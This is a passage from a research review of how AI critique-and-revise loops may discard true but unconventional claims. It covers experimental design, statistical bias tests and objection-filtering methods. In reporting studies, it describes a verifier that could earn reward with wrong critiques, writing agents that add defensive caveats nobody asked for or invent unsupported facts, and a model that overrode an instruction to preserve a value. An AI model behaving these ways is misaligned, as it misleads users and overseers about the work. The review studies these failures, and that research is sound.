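*AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a critique loop meant to avoid the trade-off. The loop comments on novelty and feasibility separately and marks a "novel core" that no edit may weaken. For ideas from the Qwen models, originality rose by 0.47 points out of 10 and feasibility by 0.67. Ideas from two stronger DeepSeek models hardly improved overall. Picking the best of three attempts made without the loop worked at least as well, so the gain may have come from the extra computation. Every version of the loop seems to have protected the core, so the experiment can't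 show whether that protection helped.

Critique may help people more when it brings in outside information. *LitPivot* (2026) describes a tool that criticises a researcher's idea using related papers. Seventeen researchers each developed ideas with this tool and with a simpler one, and rated the ideas before and after. Their novelty ratings rose by 2.29 points with the critique tool and 0.47 with the simpler one. Feasibility ratings also rose more with the critique tool, but the difference was not significant. The researchers rated their own work and chose which criticisms to accept, so an automatic critique-and-revise loop may not do as well.

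Some designers control whether critique makes ideas more or less conventional by deciding what the critic may judge. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), the critic of a draft proposal checks, among other things, whether a few people could finish the work with a university's computers. Its instructions include the line "novelty and importance are not yours to judge here", because a separate discussion handles them. *Idea2Story* (2026) instead has its reviewer judge novelty. If the reviewer finds too little, the system combines methods in a new way and submits the result for another review.

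A demand for novelty has little effect if nearly every draft already meets it. *Read, Grep, and Synthesize* (2026) reports a loop that sent an idea back only if an AI judge scored its novelty below 4 out of 5. The loop rarely ran, because 28 of 30 first drafts passed in one setting and 26 of 30 in another.

### Do AI critics dislike novelty?

AI critics differ widely in how often they call work novel. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI reviewers with human reviewers on 600 machine-learning papers. When human reviews made a claim about novelty, they called the contribution novel 62% of the time. The figure was 83% for an AI reviewer called SEA and 41% for one called DeepReview. DeepReview was the only one of the five that searched the literature, which may have made it more sceptical.

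These percentages are rough, because only 42% of the extracted statements that researchers checked were in fact claims about novelty. They also don't show which reviewer was right. Phan and colleagues checked claims against earlier papers, but this method favours reviewers who call a paper novel. Their claim is supported whenever the search finds no close match, while a claim that the paper is unoriginal is supported only if the search finds the specific paper that came first.

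Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed the questions behind published computer science papers and had models write alternatives from the same background reading. For 50 papers, two experts and two AI judges compared each paper's question with the best of five written by GPT-5.5 and chose the less obvious one.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
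|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts said many generated questions were phrased like research gaps but were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. The AI judges apparently mistook the phrasing for a real gap. The experts agreed with each other on only 60% of the papers, so their verdicts are not a firm standard either. The human questions came from well-cited papers, and a random sample might have done worse.

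Two other studies, both cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggest that models give novelty too little weight. Shin and colleagues found that AI reviews concentrate on technical validity and overlook novelty more than experts do. In Machado's study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human selectors favoured the proposals that people had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o did not. The evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' grant experiment did not favour novel proposals, unlike the human selectors in Machado's study.

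An AI judge can overrate the novelty of research questions in general and still be worse at recognising the novel ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 questions are novel, and the judge labels 80 as novel, made up of 14 novel questions and 66 ordinary ones. The label then goes to 70% of the novel questions, compared with 83% of the ordinary ones. A loop that kept only the labelled questions would lose novel questions at nearly twice the rate of ordinary ones.

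A critic can also recognise novelty without rewarding it. A grant reviewer might correctly call a proposal highly novel and then reject it because the method looks risky. The geologist's critic could likewise have praised continental drift as original and still objected that no known force could move a continent. High novelty scores would not have prevented that objection, because it was about plausibility.

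AI judges can also rate an untested idea above a tested one. Li and Chen gave a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each with a version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. When the judge read only the final texts, it rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent such mistakes. A loop that keeps whichever version its judge rates higher could therefore replace a workable idea with one that only reads better.

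### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

Over time, researchers may learn to propose whatever AI reviewers reward. Liu and colleagues model this possibility mathematically. In the model, authors choose between research designed for acceptance and exploratory research, while reviewers choose between careful checks and quick judgements based on outward signs of quality. Humans and machines can use any of these strategies, and each group gradually shifts towards whichever benefits its members more.

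In the main example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1 to produce and exploratory work costs 0.2. The author's expected payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost.

| Type of research | Careful review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

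When all reviews are careful, authors get a higher payoff from exploratory work than from acceptance-oriented work. If a share y of reviews is quick, the payoff is 0.35 + 0.2y for acceptance-oriented work and 0.45 − 0.2y for exploratory work, so authors start to switch to acceptance-oriented work once y exceeds a quarter. The model also assumes that acceptance-oriented work adds to reviewers' workload. Once more than half of authors produce it, reviewers get a higher payoff from quick reviews than from careful ones.

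These incentives reinforce each other, so the community ends up in one of two stable states. Either everyone does exploratory research and careful reviews, or everyone does acceptance-oriented research and quick reviews. Which state it reaches depends on where it starts and how fast each group adapts. Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both states, so publication counts would not reveal the difference. In the example, leaving the second state requires carefully auditing more than three quarters of submissions or offering a large enough reward for careful reviewing.

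Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. They assume that an acceptance-oriented paper that gets accepted has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, which makes the second state 40% less valuable. If the figure were 120%, the second state would be more valuable, even though everyone would behave the same way.

Another assumption of the model is that quick reviews favour acceptance-oriented work. Machado's result fits that assumption if GPT-4o's selections resemble quick reviews. But acceptance-oriented work need not be conventional. If AI reviewers behave like the judges in Sinhahajari and colleagues' experiment, authors could get better reviews by making ordinary questions sound novel. If these reviewers reward added qualifications, as Liao and colleagues found, authors could keep an unusual idea and add disclaimers.

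## How can one measure what revision discards?

Testing the hypothesis requires labeling every claim in a draft by whether it is true and whether it is unconventional. No published experiment appears to have both labels, but other studies have already tried most of the necessary methods.

### Four kinds of claim

The experiment needs both conventional and unconventional claims, with true and false examples of each. Differences in subject, length or evidence could explain why revision removes some kinds of claim more often than others, so researchers should match the claims on all three. They can match subject and length by starting from questions with two opposite answers. Two questions from the geologist's draft provide all four kinds of claim.

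| | Conventional in 1920 | Unconventional in 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| True | Greenland moves west by less than a metre a year | South America and Africa have drifted apart |
| False | South America and Africa have always been where they are now | Greenland moves west by ten metres a year or more |

When the answer to a question overturned expectations, as it did for drift, the unconventional claim is true and the conventional one is false. When the answer confirmed expectations, the reverse is true. Each draft would include only one of the two claims for any question, chosen at random. The main comparison uses only the true claims, but the drafts also need false ones, because otherwise a reviser that never removed anything would look perfect.

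Evidence is harder to match between conventional and unconventional claims. Each claim could come with one sentence of support, equally strong for both kinds. True claims should have stronger support than false ones, because otherwise the critic would have no way to tell them apart. Some drafts should state only the conclusions, since Huang and Zhang found that a model was less likely to abandon a correct answer when it came with a derivation.

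The model should write the draft itself, from notes that contain the claims but don't reveal which are true. Kumaran and colleagues found that models tend to stick with their own answers, and labelling the draft as another model's would remove that effect.

### Scoring conventionality without using truth

People should judge how likely a claim is before they learn whether it is true, because findings often seem less surprising afterwards. Researchers could show ten specialists only the claim and ask how likely it is to be true. The claim would count as unconventional if at least six gave it a probability below 50%, and as conventional if at least six gave it one above 50%.

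*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected similar predictions. It turned experiments published after March 2025 in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 questions about their outcomes, and asked experts who had not helped write the questions to answer them. The experts were right about 20% of the time, and the models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%.

A wrong prediction alone doesn't make an outcome unconventional, because the experts often had little idea what would happen. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The useful cases are the roughly 20% of the most predictable group that experts thought they could foresee but got wrong.

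Models could score many more claims than experts could. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, calculated the perplexity of the abstracts of more than two million papers that appeared after the models' training. Perplexity is high when a model assigns a text a low probability. Papers that a panel of 11 scientists had nominated as surprising scored higher on average than papers rated unsurprising. Replacing words with synonyms changed a score by less than half a standard deviation, so the measure depends on more than phrasing.

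Perplexity can be calculated without checking whether a claim is true, as the experiment requires. But a whole abstract can score high because its topic is unfamiliar, even if nobody would doubt its main claim. Asking several models how likely a single claim is to be true would fit the definition better. The models that Zhang and Evans used ranked papers almost identically (correlations of at least 0.93), so the answers would not be independent, and experts should still rate a sample of the claims. The scoring models should also differ from the model being tested, because otherwise the experiment might show only that a model removes claims it rates as unlikely.

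### Where to find unconventional truths

Findings published after a model's training are the most obvious source, because a model that already knows a surprising finding may keep it from memory. *SciPredict*'s starting date of March 2025 is probably too early for the newest models, so the experiment would need newer papers. For models that can search the web, it could follow *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), which took 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers and excluded those papers from search.

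Researchers can also test directly whether a model relies on memory. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) compares its models' results on older mathematics papers with those on 1,418 papers posted after the models' release, where a model that relied on memory should do worse. Similarly, a reviser that kept old surprising findings much more often than new ones would probably be recognising the old ones.

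Some surprising findings turn out to be wrong, and other laboratories have had the least time to repeat the latest experiments. Researchers would therefore have to choose between findings too new to be in the model's training data and findings that someone has confirmed.

Computer-checked mathematics mostly avoids this problem, since a checked proof immediately settles whether a claim is true. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent results by AI agents. One is a proof in percolation theory, which studies how connected clusters form in random networks. The proof has a version for the proof checker Lean, but specialists had long expected the result, so it would count as conventional. A disproof is more useful if most mathematicians believed the conjecture, because it then supplies both a true unconventional claim and a false conventional one. The list includes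 the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart.

Someone would have to find out what mathematicians believed before the answer was known, which is difficult once the answer is famous. The draft should also state the result without its proof, because a critic could check the proof.

Corrected answer keys are a third source. Chandra and colleagues tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems, with solutions from the experts who contributed them. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several problems wrong, but when the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answers to those problems all matched the corrected solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Each of these problems supplies a true answer that contradicted an expert's solution and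 a false one that the expert had accepted. A critic relying on the original solution would have objected to the true answer.

"Several" cases are too few for an experiment, but *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides more. Physicists audited six benchmarks and attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to the benchmark, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. Not all of the 194 involve a false answer in the key. One question about the energy of a magnetic system didn't specify a convention, and the two possible conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so neither answer is false. Grading errors don't provide false keys either. In one case the grader rejected P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

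Even when a correction to an answer key is right, it shows only that whoever wrote the key was wrong. Many corrected answers are obscure rather than unconventional, since few physicists have a prior opinion about the third decimal place of an energy. Corrected answers should therefore go to the same panel as other claims.

Corrected answer keys may be more valuable as a warning that labels can be wrong. A study using the original key would have counted Astra's right answers as errors and their removal as a success. Researchers should recheck claims labelled false, especially surprising ones. They should also recheck some claims labelled true, because comparing a key with a model's answers can't reveal a mistake that both share.

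### What to compare the critique with

A rewrite can lose claims for reasons unrelated to critique. It may compress a paragraph, or it may turn out differently each time. Byun and colleagues allowed for this variation by rerunning their system under matched conditions. The same drafts should therefore go through the full critique-and-revise step and four control versions of it.

| Control | What the writer receives | What it isolates |
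|---|---|---|
| Rerun without critique | The draft and a request to improve it | Losses from rewriting and from chance |
| Polish only | The draft and a request to improve the wording | Losses from rewording alone |
| Critique of another text | The draft and objections to a different draft | The effect of receiving criticism, whatever its content |
| Critique withheld | The draft and a statement that a critic found faults | The effect of expecting criticism |

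The critique of another text has to look plausible, or the writer will ignore it. It should come from a draft on the same subject and contain about as many objections as the real critique, and they should be equally severe. If the writer removes as much in response to it as to the real critique, the content of the objections hardly matters.

Researchers can withhold a critique from the writer and count how many of the claims it flagged disappear anyway, which shows how much of the loss the objections caused. They could also pass on a random half of the objections in each critique. They could then measure the effect of a single objection by comparing the flagged claims whose objections reached the writer with those whose objections did not.

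This also separates the critic's contribution from the reviser's. Suppose the loop removes 20% of unconventional truths and 10% of conventional ones. The critic may have flagged 40% of the unconventional truths and 20% of the conventional ones, and the reviser removed half of the flagged claims in each group. Or the critic may have flagged 20% of each group, and the reviser removed all of the flagged unconventional claims but only half of the flagged conventional ones. Both cases would produce the same gap in the final texts.

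### The main estimate and the sample size

Judges would compare each revised text with a list of the draft's claims and mark every claim as kept, softened, retracted or dropped. They should not know which version produced the text. Blinding may fail if the critiqued versions are full of disclaimers, so the judges should also guess which version produced each text. How often they guess correctly would show how well the blinding worked.

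The main estimate is the percentage of true unconventional claims lost minus the percentage of true conventional claims lost. To find how much of this gap critique causes, researchers would subtract the gap in the rerun without critique. For example, if the full loop loses 20% of true unconventional claims and 10% of true conventional ones, the gap is 10 points. If the rerun loses 6% and 4%, its gap is 2 points, so critique accounts for 8 of the 10 points.

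Softening should be measured separately, because it may change what readers do. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, other models played readers deciding whether to pursue a research project. Their responses called for an explanation of what was new 84% of the time after a hedged answer and 23% of the time after an unhedged one, even though every question was open.

The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of true claims needed in each group:

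n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two loss rates, and the constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For losses of 20% and 10%, n is 196, so the test needs about 200 unconventional truths and 200 conventional ones. Smaller gaps take more claims, about 420 per group to tell 4% from 1% and about 3,800 to tell 12% from 10%. Estimating the 8 points due to critique would take more than twice as many claims as comparing 20% with 10%, unless the same claims go through both versions.

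Claims from the same document provide less information than the same number from separate documents, since one harsh critique can remove several at once. If each draft has m claims of one kind, and r is the correlation between the removal of one and the removal of another, the number of claims needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With five claims per draft and a correlation of 0.1, a requirement of 200 claims becomes 280. Putting both kinds of claim in every draft recovers some of the lost precision, because a harsh critique then raises both loss rates. Liao and colleagues accounted for shared documents by resampling whole papers rather than single claims when calculating their margins of error.

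If each question has two opposite answers, a test needs 400 questions to include 200 where the expected answer is true and 200 where the surprising one is. *SciPredict*, which is about that size, took 7,380 hours of expert time, or about 18 hours per question. This test would take longer, because researchers would have to screen many findings to obtain 200 that overturned expectations.

### The outcome test

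A gap in true-claim loss doesn't show that a reviser is biased, since a calibrated reviser with one threshold can also produce it. A popular test for bias, which Gary Becker proposed for bank loans, looks at how decisions turn out. If borrowers from one group repay more often than other borrowers, the bank may be lending only to the safest applicants in that group. Researchers have applied this outcome test to lending, hiring, policing and publication decisions (Gaebler and Goel, 2024, *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*).

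For revision, the test would compare how often deleted unconventional claims and deleted conventional claims were true. If the unconventional ones were true more often, the reviser would seem to apply a stricter standard to unconventional claims.

This test gives the wrong answer in the earlier example of 200 claims. The reviser applies the same threshold, 0.75, to conventional and unconventional claims, but 69% of the conventional claims it deletes are true, compared with 20% of the unconventional ones. The test therefore indicates a bias against conventional claims. Now suppose the reviser raises the threshold to 0.85 for unconventional claims only. It deletes all 100 of them, half of which are true. Because 69% is still higher than 50%, the test still indicates a bias against conventional claims, although the reviser is now biased against unconventional ones.

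The test fails because it averages over every deleted claim, including those far below the threshold. Statisticians call this infra-marginality. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate it with police who search any driver at least 10% likely to carry contraband. If the suspicious drivers in one group are 75% likely to carry it and those in another group 50% likely, searches will succeed at those rates even though the police apply the same threshold to both groups. Simoiu and colleagues also construct two situations that have the same search and success rates but in which the police are biased against opposite groups, so no test that uses only those rates could distinguish the two.

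Claims close to the threshold are more informative, because their chance of being true shows where the threshold lies. One way to find them is to compare a lenient critic with a strict one. If the strict critic deletes everything the lenient one does and more, the extra claims it deletes are the borderline ones.

| | Conventional | Unconventional |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted in the lenient version | 10, of which 5 true | 20, of which 4 true |
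| Deleted in the strict version | 20, of which 12 true | 30, of which 11 true |
| True share of all strict deletions | 60% | 37% |
| True share of the ten additional deletions | 70% | 70% |

Comparing 60% with 37%, as the outcome test does, would suggest a bias against conventional claims. But borderline claims of both kinds were true equally often, so the reviser apparently held them to the same standard. If 90% of the additional unconventional claims it deleted had been true, that would have been evidence of bias against unconventional claims.

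Gaebler and Goel consider a similar method for human decisions persuasive but rarely usable, because it requires cases to reach decision-makers more or less at random. But experimenters working with models can assign critics at random.

A reviser could also rank a draft's claims, with the one it would give up last at the top. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) compares neighbours in such a ranking, which should have nearly equal chances of success if the list is long. If the claims' probabilities of being true were spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbours would differ by an average of 10 percentage points in a list of nine claims and 2 in a list of 49. The ranking would be biased if unconventional claims were true more often than the conventional ones ranked just above them.

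Gaebler and Goel's own solution combines two comparisons. Applied to claims, their test indicates bias against unconventional claims only if the reviser keeps a smaller share of them than of conventional claims, and the unconventional claims it keeps are true more often than the conventional ones it keeps. In the 200-claim example at a threshold of 0.75, the reviser keeps 50% of the unconventional claims and 74% of the conventional ones. But only 80% of the kept unconventional claims are true, compared with 97% of the kept conventional ones, so the test correctly finds no evidence of bias.

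This test would also miss much real bias, because it could detect bias only if more than 97% of the kept unconventional claims were true. And it can give a false alarm when true and false claims are much easier to tell apart in one group than in the other. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a bank applies the same threshold to everyone, yet one group both receives fewer loans and repays a larger share of them.

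All of these tests depend on how common true claims are in each group. If researchers make half of the unconventional claims in an experiment true, the share of deleted claims that were true partly reflects that choice. The outcome test and its refinements should therefore be run on drafts that models wrote without planted claims. The main estimate doesn't have this problem, because it counts only true claims.

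### Errors in extracting and judging claims

Measuring what revision discards requires dividing each draft into claims, usually with a model, and mistakes in this step can look like effects of revision. *MedScore* (2025) lists common faults in claims extracted from medical answers. Some claims are not in the source, and others contain a vague reference, omit a condition or repeat another claim. Suppose a draft includes the claim that Greenland moves ten metres a year if the old longitude readings are right. If the extractor leaves out the condition, a revision that keeps the whole sentence will seem to have softened the claim. Unconventional claims probably come with conditions more often than conventional ones, so this error alone could make revision seem to soften them more.

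*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that a text's factuality score also depends on how many claims it is divided into. If an extractor splits continental drift into four claims and the fossil's location into one, removing continental drift counts as four losses and removing the location counts as one. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by listing the claims once, from the draft, and using that list for every version, as Liao and colleagues did.

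A claim also has to make sense outside its paragraph, but adding context can introduce errors. In *TriQua* (2026), the extractor that was best at making claims self-contained sometimes added information that wasn't in the source. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) suggests checking whether the missing context would change the verdict on the claim. People should approve the list of claims before revision begins, particularly if some are unconventional, because a model may correct those without being asked. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues gave Llama 4 Scout an altered date of 2013 for a Bohemian battle and told it to preserve every value, but it wrote the real date, 1620.

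AI judges can also favor the familiar. Kochelka and colleagues had nine models turn true and altered facts into sentences, then asked AI judges to score how faithfully the sentences reflected the input. On a five-point scale, Kimi K3 scored sentences about altered facts 0.05 points lower than those about true facts, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them 0.18 points lower. On a sample that people had also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true facts and 0.16 for altered ones. Kimi agreed well with people overall, but its 0.19-point bias toward true facts was larger than the 0.05-point difference it had measured.

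If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct its figures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both give the standard formula. Applied to claims, it is

true loss = (measured loss + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of removed claims that the judge marks as removed, and specificity is the share of surviving claims that it marks as surviving. Suppose revision removes 10% of true conventional claims and 10% of true unconventional ones. The judge catches 90% of the removals in both groups, but wrongly marks as removed 5% of the surviving conventional claims and 15% of the surviving unconventional ones. The measured losses would then be 13.5% and 22.5%, a gap of 9 points even though the true losses are equal.

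Correcting each group with its own error rates gives 10% for both. Correcting both with the rates for conventional claims still gives 10% for conventional claims but 20.6% for unconventional ones, which widens the false gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates for two models can even reverse a comparison of their accuracy. In one case, the corrected estimates ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's verdicts separately for conventional and unconventional claims, and preferably for each version of the revision as well.

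The judge that tracks claims should not also be used to determine which are true. Liao and colleagues checked their automatic judge of support by having two students label a sample using the same evidence summaries. Both students agreed with 9 of the 12 "supported" labels and none of the 12 "overstated" labels.

Truth labels should also be based on the draft's original wording. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, had 11 models check claims against tables and figures from scientific papers. Rewriting claims in a cautious tone raised the models' estimated probability of support by 2 to 9 points for refuted claims, while polishing had little effect. Accuracy mostly did not fall, but a judge that sees only the softened version of a false claim is still more likely to call it true.

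## Which changes to the procedure protect true claims?

Developers can try to protect true claims by limiting which objections the writer sees or how the writer may respond to them. Some experiments support screening the objections. The case for limiting the response relies more on inference from experiments designed for other purposes. None of these studies sorted claims by how unconventional they were, so their results concern the loss of true claims in general.

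### Keeping rejected objections away from the writer

In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, Chang (2026) divided the work among three agents with separate contexts. A reviewer reads the draft and lists questions about it, each on a single point. For each question, a filter estimates how likely a careful reader who knows the field is to misunderstand or challenge the claim. It passes on questions that score at least 50% by default, or a lower threshold if the user wants more rigour. The writer sees the draft and the approved questions but never the rejected ones. The writer puts useful follow-up questions in a future work section at the end, without changing the main text to address them.

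Chang tested this on 25 short drafts about business projects, which the system had to expand into reports of about 500 words for a supervisor. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, played all three roles, and a DeepSeek model counted the defensive additions. One draft set a target of cutting average processing time from 14 days to five. When GPT-6.1 Sol expanded this draft without any special procedure, it added that delivering the technology alone "would not demonstrate that the project's objectives have been achieved", though the draft had never suggested otherwise.

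| Procedure | Defensive additions | Source claims kept, of 509 | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expansion | 59 | 409 (80.35%) | 2 |
| "Avoid defensive writing" | 7 | 398 (78.19%) | 51 |
| Reviewer, filter and writer | 2 | 474 (93.12%) | 0 |

Forbidding defensive writing removed most of the additions but saved no claims, and the reports now contained 51 facts that the drafts did not support. Chang doesn't explain the invented facts. Perhaps the model still had to write 500 words and used made-up detail in place of caveats. Some objections also remained, reworded. In the processing-time report, the model no longer denied anything, but wrote that delivery should "be assessed against operational improvements as well as completion of the technology".

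Chang also tried giving the writer every objection with its estimated probability and telling it to ignore the unlikely ones. This made the reports more defensive, and an objection with a probability of only 10% ended up in the text. Chang attributes this to an effect that earlier research calls contextual entrainment, in which words in a model's context become more likely to appear in its output, even when they are irrelevant. Telling the writer to ignore an objection still puts the objection's words in its context. The same problem would arise if one agent reviewed, filtered and wrote in a single conversation, because the rejected objections would remain in its history. Chang gives no counts for this test and did not test the explanation directly.

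### How much did the separation contribute?

A one-sentence instruction did about as well as the three agents. When Chang told the model that it need not consider any doubts or claims that were missing from the original draft, it made one defensive addition and kept 487 of the 509 claims (96%). The writer in the three-agent system gets a version of the same instruction, so the instruction may account for most of the improvement. However, the three-agent system still lets the report answer objections that readers are likely to raise, while the report answers none with the instruction alone.

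Chang's tests of how to present objections are more relevant to critique-and-revise steps. The writer received a list of points to address, and Chang counted how many of the draft's other claims remained after revision.

| Form of the critique | Points addressed | Unrelated claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Compound points | 89% | 40% |
| Single points | 98% | 70% |
| Single points, with an instruction not to weaken other claims | 97% | 88% |

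With compound points, the writer lost or weakened 60% of the claims that the critique had not mentioned. Splitting the points and adding one instruction reduced this to 12%, and the writer still addressed nearly every point. The comparison isn't exact, because compound points touch more of a draft and so leave fewer unrelated claims to count (201, compared with 346). But a developer could easily add both changes to almost any loop.

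The evidence comes from one author, 25 drafts and an AI assessor whose judgements no person checked. The task was to expand a draft, and the baseline had no explicit critique, so the figures don't show how much a standard critique-and-revise step would have lost. Chang also compared the reports only with the drafts, so a false claim that survived counted as a success.

The filter's criterion could be a problem for unconventional claims. The filter admits an objection if readers are likely to raise it, whether or not it is sound. Almost any geologist in 1920 would have asked what force could move a continent, so that objection would have reached the writer. Few would have challenged the claim that the Earth is less than two billion years old, so the filter would have rejected a sound objection to it. The writer is instructed to answer approved objections by explaining the claim, so it need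 not have dropped continental drift, but it would have had no good explanation to give.

### Checking objections before acting on them

A filter could instead check whether an objection is correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this for mathematical proofs. They first trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding the verifier for matching mathematicians' scores.

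A verifier can earn that reward with a wrong critique. Suppose a proof breaks down at step 7, but the verifier places the error in step 3, which is sound, and gives the proof a 0. The score is right, so the verifier earns the full reward. A writer who acted on its critique would rewrite step 3 and leave the error in step 7.

To close the loophole, the researchers had mathematicians rate the critiques. They trained a second model on these ratings to check whether the alleged faults exist and justify the score, and they made the verifier's reward depend on this check. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. A critic can therefore be right about whether a text has faults and still list some that don't exist, which testing only its overall verdicts would not reveal.

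The model that supplied the reward also graded the result, so the verifier may partly have learned that model's preferences. Shao and colleagues also measured the quality of critiques, not how many sound steps survived revision. But they found the check reliable enough to label training data. They generated several critiques of each new proof and had the second model assess every alleged fault several times. A critique counted only if most of these assessments confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement. They argue that it works because judging an alleged fault is easier than finding one.

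*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) uses a similar check while solving problems, without training a new model. One model writes a solution, then a "bug report" on it. An optional step reviews the report and deletes any fault that isn't real. The model then revises the solution and repeats the process. The pipeline accepts a solution only after it passes verification five times.

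With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When the same models picked the best of 32 attempts instead, they earned 21% to 38% of the marks. The researchers did not run the pipeline without the review of the bug report, so that step's contribution is unknown. From experience, they say that the verifier seldom misses a serious error but sometimes reports gaps that mathematicians would not consider gaps.

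In the earlier example of 200 claims, the critic objects to 28 true claims and 48 false ones, and a simple loop deletes them all. Suppose a checker first reviews these objections and upholds 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the mistaken ones. The loop would then delete about 8 true claims and 43 false ones, so about 20 more true claims and 5 more false ones would remain. A learned gate could not separate individual claims this way, because it only decides whether to revise an answer at all.

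The check could still favour conventional claims. If the checker also relies on what sounds plausible, it might, for example, uphold 20% of the mistaken objections to conventional claims but 60% of those to unconventional ones. The check would then reduce the loss of true conventional claims from 20% to 4%, but the loss of true unconventional claims only from 20% to 12%, creating a gap of 8 percentage points. A checker that shares the critic's knowledge is most likely to have this bias, because it may find the same bad objections convincing.

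### Requiring evidence for an objection

Huang and Yang also required the verifier to quote the passage where each fault occurs and explain what is wrong with it. They did not test this requirement separately either. It should at least eliminate vague complaints, including the objection that a claim sounds unlikely, which gives a reviser nothing it had not already considered.

It would not have protected continental drift, because "no known force could do this" is a specific objection with a reason behind it. Another part of the same instructions might have helped more. The verifier must classify each fault as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the argument for it is incomplete. When it finds a gap, it assumes the conclusion is true and checks the rest. The missing force was a justification gap, and a reviser that classified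 it as one could have kept the claim and stated that its mechanism was unknown.

The pipeline is stricter in its final step, where it rejects a solution if a major gap remains. This suits an olympiad, where an unproved answer earns little credit, but not a text about the natural world, where the arguments for many true claims are incomplete. However, the model can reject an objection it judges mistaken, and the instructions then encourage it to clarify the solution so that the misunderstanding doesn't recur. Freeman and colleagues' procedure, by contrast, required the model to correct every flaw it had named.

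Strictly requiring the critic to give evidence against a claim could let many false claims through. If a draft cites a survey that never took place, a critic without a search engine may correctly flag the survey as doubtful but have no evidence against it. In intrinsic self-correction the critic never has new evidence, so it could refute a false claim only by finding an error in the reasoning or recalling a fact that contradicts the claim. The requirement therefore suits critics that can look things up.

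### Keeping the claim, or a record of it

A reviser could also respond to an objection by lowering its stated confidence in the claim instead of deleting it, much as Cherian and colleagues' system gave a weaker guarantee for an answer instead of cutting more of it. But it is hard to know how far to lower it. Suppose a critic objects to true claims half as often as to false ones. By Bayes' rule, one objection should then lower confidence in a claim from 60% to 43%. If the critic repeats the objection in later rounds and the reviser counts it each time, confidence falls to 27% and then to 16% without any new evidence. Models may also overreact to a single objection, as Gemma did when it could not see its first answer. The reviser should therefore record which objections it has already counted, and ideally calculate the new probability from the critic's past accuracy. Even then, false claims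 stay in the text, where they can mislead any reader or program that ignores the probabilities.

If the reviser does delete claims, it could return a list of them, each with the objection that led to its removal. The geologist's list would have had two entries:

- South America and Africa once formed a single land mass and have since drifted apart. *Objection: no known force could move a continent.*
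- Greenland is moving west by ten metres a year or more. *Objection: the longitude measurements are too imprecise.*

A reader could then see that the second objection is to the evidence for the claim, while the first is only that an explanation is missing. Chang's filter keeps a similar record of every objection, including the ones it rejected, but Chang did not test whether the record helps anyone. The list of removed claims is also a proposal that these experiments did not test.

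The value of a list of removed claims would depend on how strict the reviser is. In the example of 200 claims, a reviser with a threshold of 0.5 removes 50 claims, of which 10 are true. One with a threshold of 0.83 removes 126, of which 68 are true, so more than half the list would be worth restoring. If nobody has time to read the whole list, someone could check a random sample to estimate how many true claims the loop removes.

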